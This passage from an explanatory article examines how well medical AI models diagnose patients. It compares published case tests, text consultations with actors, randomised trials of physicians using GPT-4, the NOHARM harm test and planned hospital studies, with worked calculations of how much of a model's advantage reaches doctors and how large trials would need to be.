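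The tasks also differed, because the physicians had to arrive at a diagnosis, while a model got credit if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere on its lists. A list can still be useful, since GPT-4o took five seconds and cost three cents per patient, and a geneticist could check its suggestions against the patient's DNA. But someone would also have to investigate the wrong suggestions, and neither study measured how much work that would take.

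CaBot's higher score doesn't show how much models improved between the two studies, because the patients, the letters and the grading all differed. Both studies do show that success on published cases carries over only partly to real care. A model that finds most CPC diagnoses can still miss most of the diagnoses that a patient's own doctors never considered.

### Consultations with actors

Having a model read a record doesn't test how well it can talk with patients. Google researchers have tested this skill by having models and primary care physicians hold text conversations with actors playing patients. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives results for three such studies.

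| Study | Scenarios | Measure | Physicians | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, 2025 | 159 consultations | Correct diagnosis first | 66% | 78% |
| Saab and colleagues, 2026 | Consultations with skin photographs, heart tracings and documents | Correct diagnosis in the top three | 68% | 80% |
| Liévin and colleagues, 2026 | 100 series of visits | Appropriate management plan at the first visit | 72% | 95% |

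The models did well even though they had to take the history themselves. The third study also provides evidence about treatment. Text chat probably held the physicians back, because they were used to seeing and hearing their patients and couldn't examine anyone. Actors are also easier patients than most, because they have learned a history written with a diagnosis in mind and have no reason to be confused, frightened or evasive about it.

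### When a doctor uses the model

Hospitals are unlikely to let a model diagnose alone, so its accuracy matters mainly through its effect on the doctor. Goh and colleagues tested that effect in two randomised trials with GPT-4. In the 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked on six diagnostic vignettes based on real patients. The cases had never been made public, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised them. Physicians earned points for the diagnosis, the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and the next steps. In the 2025 trial, 92 physicians worked on five vignettes about what to do for a patient.

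The results can be put on the same footing as McDuff and colleagues' experiment with CPCs by working out how much of the model's advantage reached the physicians:

share passed on = (physicians with the model − physicians without it) ÷ (model alone − physicians without it)

| Study | Physicians without the model | Physicians with it | Model alone | Share passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024: diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
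| McDuff and colleagues: CPCs, top ten | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025: management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

In all three studies, the physicians without the model could consult ordinary references. The shares are rough because two of the studies used only five or six cases. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 scored 18 points higher than the physicians, but access to it raised their score by only two points, a difference too small to distinguish from no benefit.

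For example, suppose that a doctor working alone would diagnose 60 of 100 patients correctly, and a model would diagnose 80 correctly.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 50 | 10 |
| Doctor wrong | 30 | 10 |

The model can help only with the 30 patients whom it diagnoses correctly and the doctor doesn't. It can do harm with the 10 whom only the doctor gets right. Let *a* be the share of the 30 for whom the doctor accepts the model's answer, and *b* the share of the 10 for whom the doctor wrongly gives up a correct one. If the patients whom both get wrong stay wrong, then:

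patients diagnosed correctly = 60 + 30*a* − 10*b*

A doctor who accepts 30% of the good corrections and 20% of the bad ones gets 60 + 9 − 2 = 67 patients right, compared with the model's 80. To match the model, the doctor could accept 80% of the good corrections and 40% of the bad ones. A doctor who always knew which answer to trust would get 90 right. But a doctor who didn't think of a disease often has little basis for recognising it as the right answer, and a wrong suggestion can look just as plausible.

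Buckley and colleagues think that models would help more if doctors saw the argument for a diagnosis and not just its name. They cite psychological research in which people working together made better diagnoses when they shared their reasoning. This is plausible, but a persuasive argument could raise *b* as well as *a*. Physicians rated CaBot's discussions above the experts', so doctors might find it hard to reject a wrong diagnosis that was argued equally well. Researchers could test this by recording each doctor's answer before and after seeing the model's, then reporting changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to wrong.

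The trials also gave doctors vignettes that already contained the relevant facts, so they didn't have to gather them. In practice, someone has to decide what to tell the model. The man with lead poisoning in the earlier example never mentioned the old paint. If he typed the same account into a chatbot, the answer would depend on whether its follow-up questions covered his evenings, and Braitsch and colleagues found that models often stop asking questions too early. He would also be less able than a doctor to tell a good answer from a bad one. A model's score on complete vignettes therefore doesn't measure its usefulness to patients, even for diseases it usually diagnoses correctly.

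### Whether the ranking carries over

Even if all the scores were too high, published cases could still help a hospital choose between models, as long as the model that did best on those cases also did best in real care. Most of these studies tested only one or two models, so they can't show whether it did. In Boston, o1 did better than the older GPT-4o, as the CPC scores of OpenAI's models would have suggested. In Shyr and colleagues' study, GPT-4o beat a much smaller model by only three patients. Sarvari and Al-fagih tested enough models to rank them, but which model came first depended on the judge.

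The most relevant evidence comes from NOHARM, a test described in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*. It uses 100 real consultations in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm, with three ratings for each, and the recommendations of 31 models were compared with these ratings. The models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and their safety was only moderately correlated with their scores on existing tests of AI and medical knowledge.

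To illustrate what "moderately" could mean, suppose the correlation were 0.5 and both sets of scores followed a bell curve. If a hospital picked two models at random and chose the one with the higher test score, it would get the safer model about two times in three, compared with one time in two if it tossed a coin. The test score would be useful, but not enough to rely on alone.

NOHARM measures harmful advice rather than diagnosis, and those existing tests differ from a set of CPCs, so CPC scores could well correlate more strongly with diagnostic accuracy in a hospital. But when Alaa and colleagues compared exam questions with hospital notes, the model ranked sixth on the exam came first on the notes, which is a reason not to assume a stronger correlation. None of these studies ranked a large group of models on published cases and then ranked the same models on hospital patients or with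 doctors using them, so it remains unknown whether the CPC ranking holds in real care.

Testing this on records would take fairly little work. Researchers could run 30 models on the CPCs and on the triage notes of 300 emergency patients. At two minutes per list of diagnoses, a physician would need 300 hours to grade the 9,000 lists from the triage notes. With 300 patients, each model's score would have a margin of error of about five points. The number of models matters as much as the number of patients. With 30 models, a measured correlation of 0.5 between CPC scores and emergency scores would be compatible with a true value between about 0.2 and 0.7. The same measured correlation with 15 models would be compatible with no relationship.

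Ranking models by how well doctors perform with them would be much harder, and perhaps less useful. If doctors gain 11% to 50% of a model's advantage, as in the two diagnostic studies, a 10-point difference between two models would shrink to about one to five points. A hospital might then benefit more from teaching its doctors when to trust a model than from switching to a better one.

### Studies in hospitals

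Microsoft plans to test its orchestrator at Beth Israel Deaconess. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. EconoTimes reported on October 24, 2026 that Microsoft had not given a start date. A day earlier, 박 (2026) described the study as already under way in the emergency department and elsewhere in the hospital, in the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Neither report contains results.

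This study would remove several doubts about written cases, because patients would describe their illness in their own words, nobody would know the outcome in advance, and the answers couldn't be in the training data. But if the physicians make their evaluations independently, the study will show how accurate the orchestrator is, but not whether it makes physicians more accurate or patients healthier. To find that out, researchers would have to randomly assign some physicians to use the system and others to work without it, then follow their patients.

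Such trials are difficult to run. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told Michigan Public that designing them is "a very challenging process". Their size is one reason. Suppose doctors' working diagnosis is seriously wrong for 10% of patients, and a model would reduce that to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% threshold, the trial would need:

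patients per group = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,200

The researchers would have to follow about 6,400 patients long enough to learn each one's correct diagnosis. By then, the model they tested would probably be out of date. Hospitals will therefore often have to judge a new model partly from trials of an older one, and the written tests will have to show at least that the new model is no worse.
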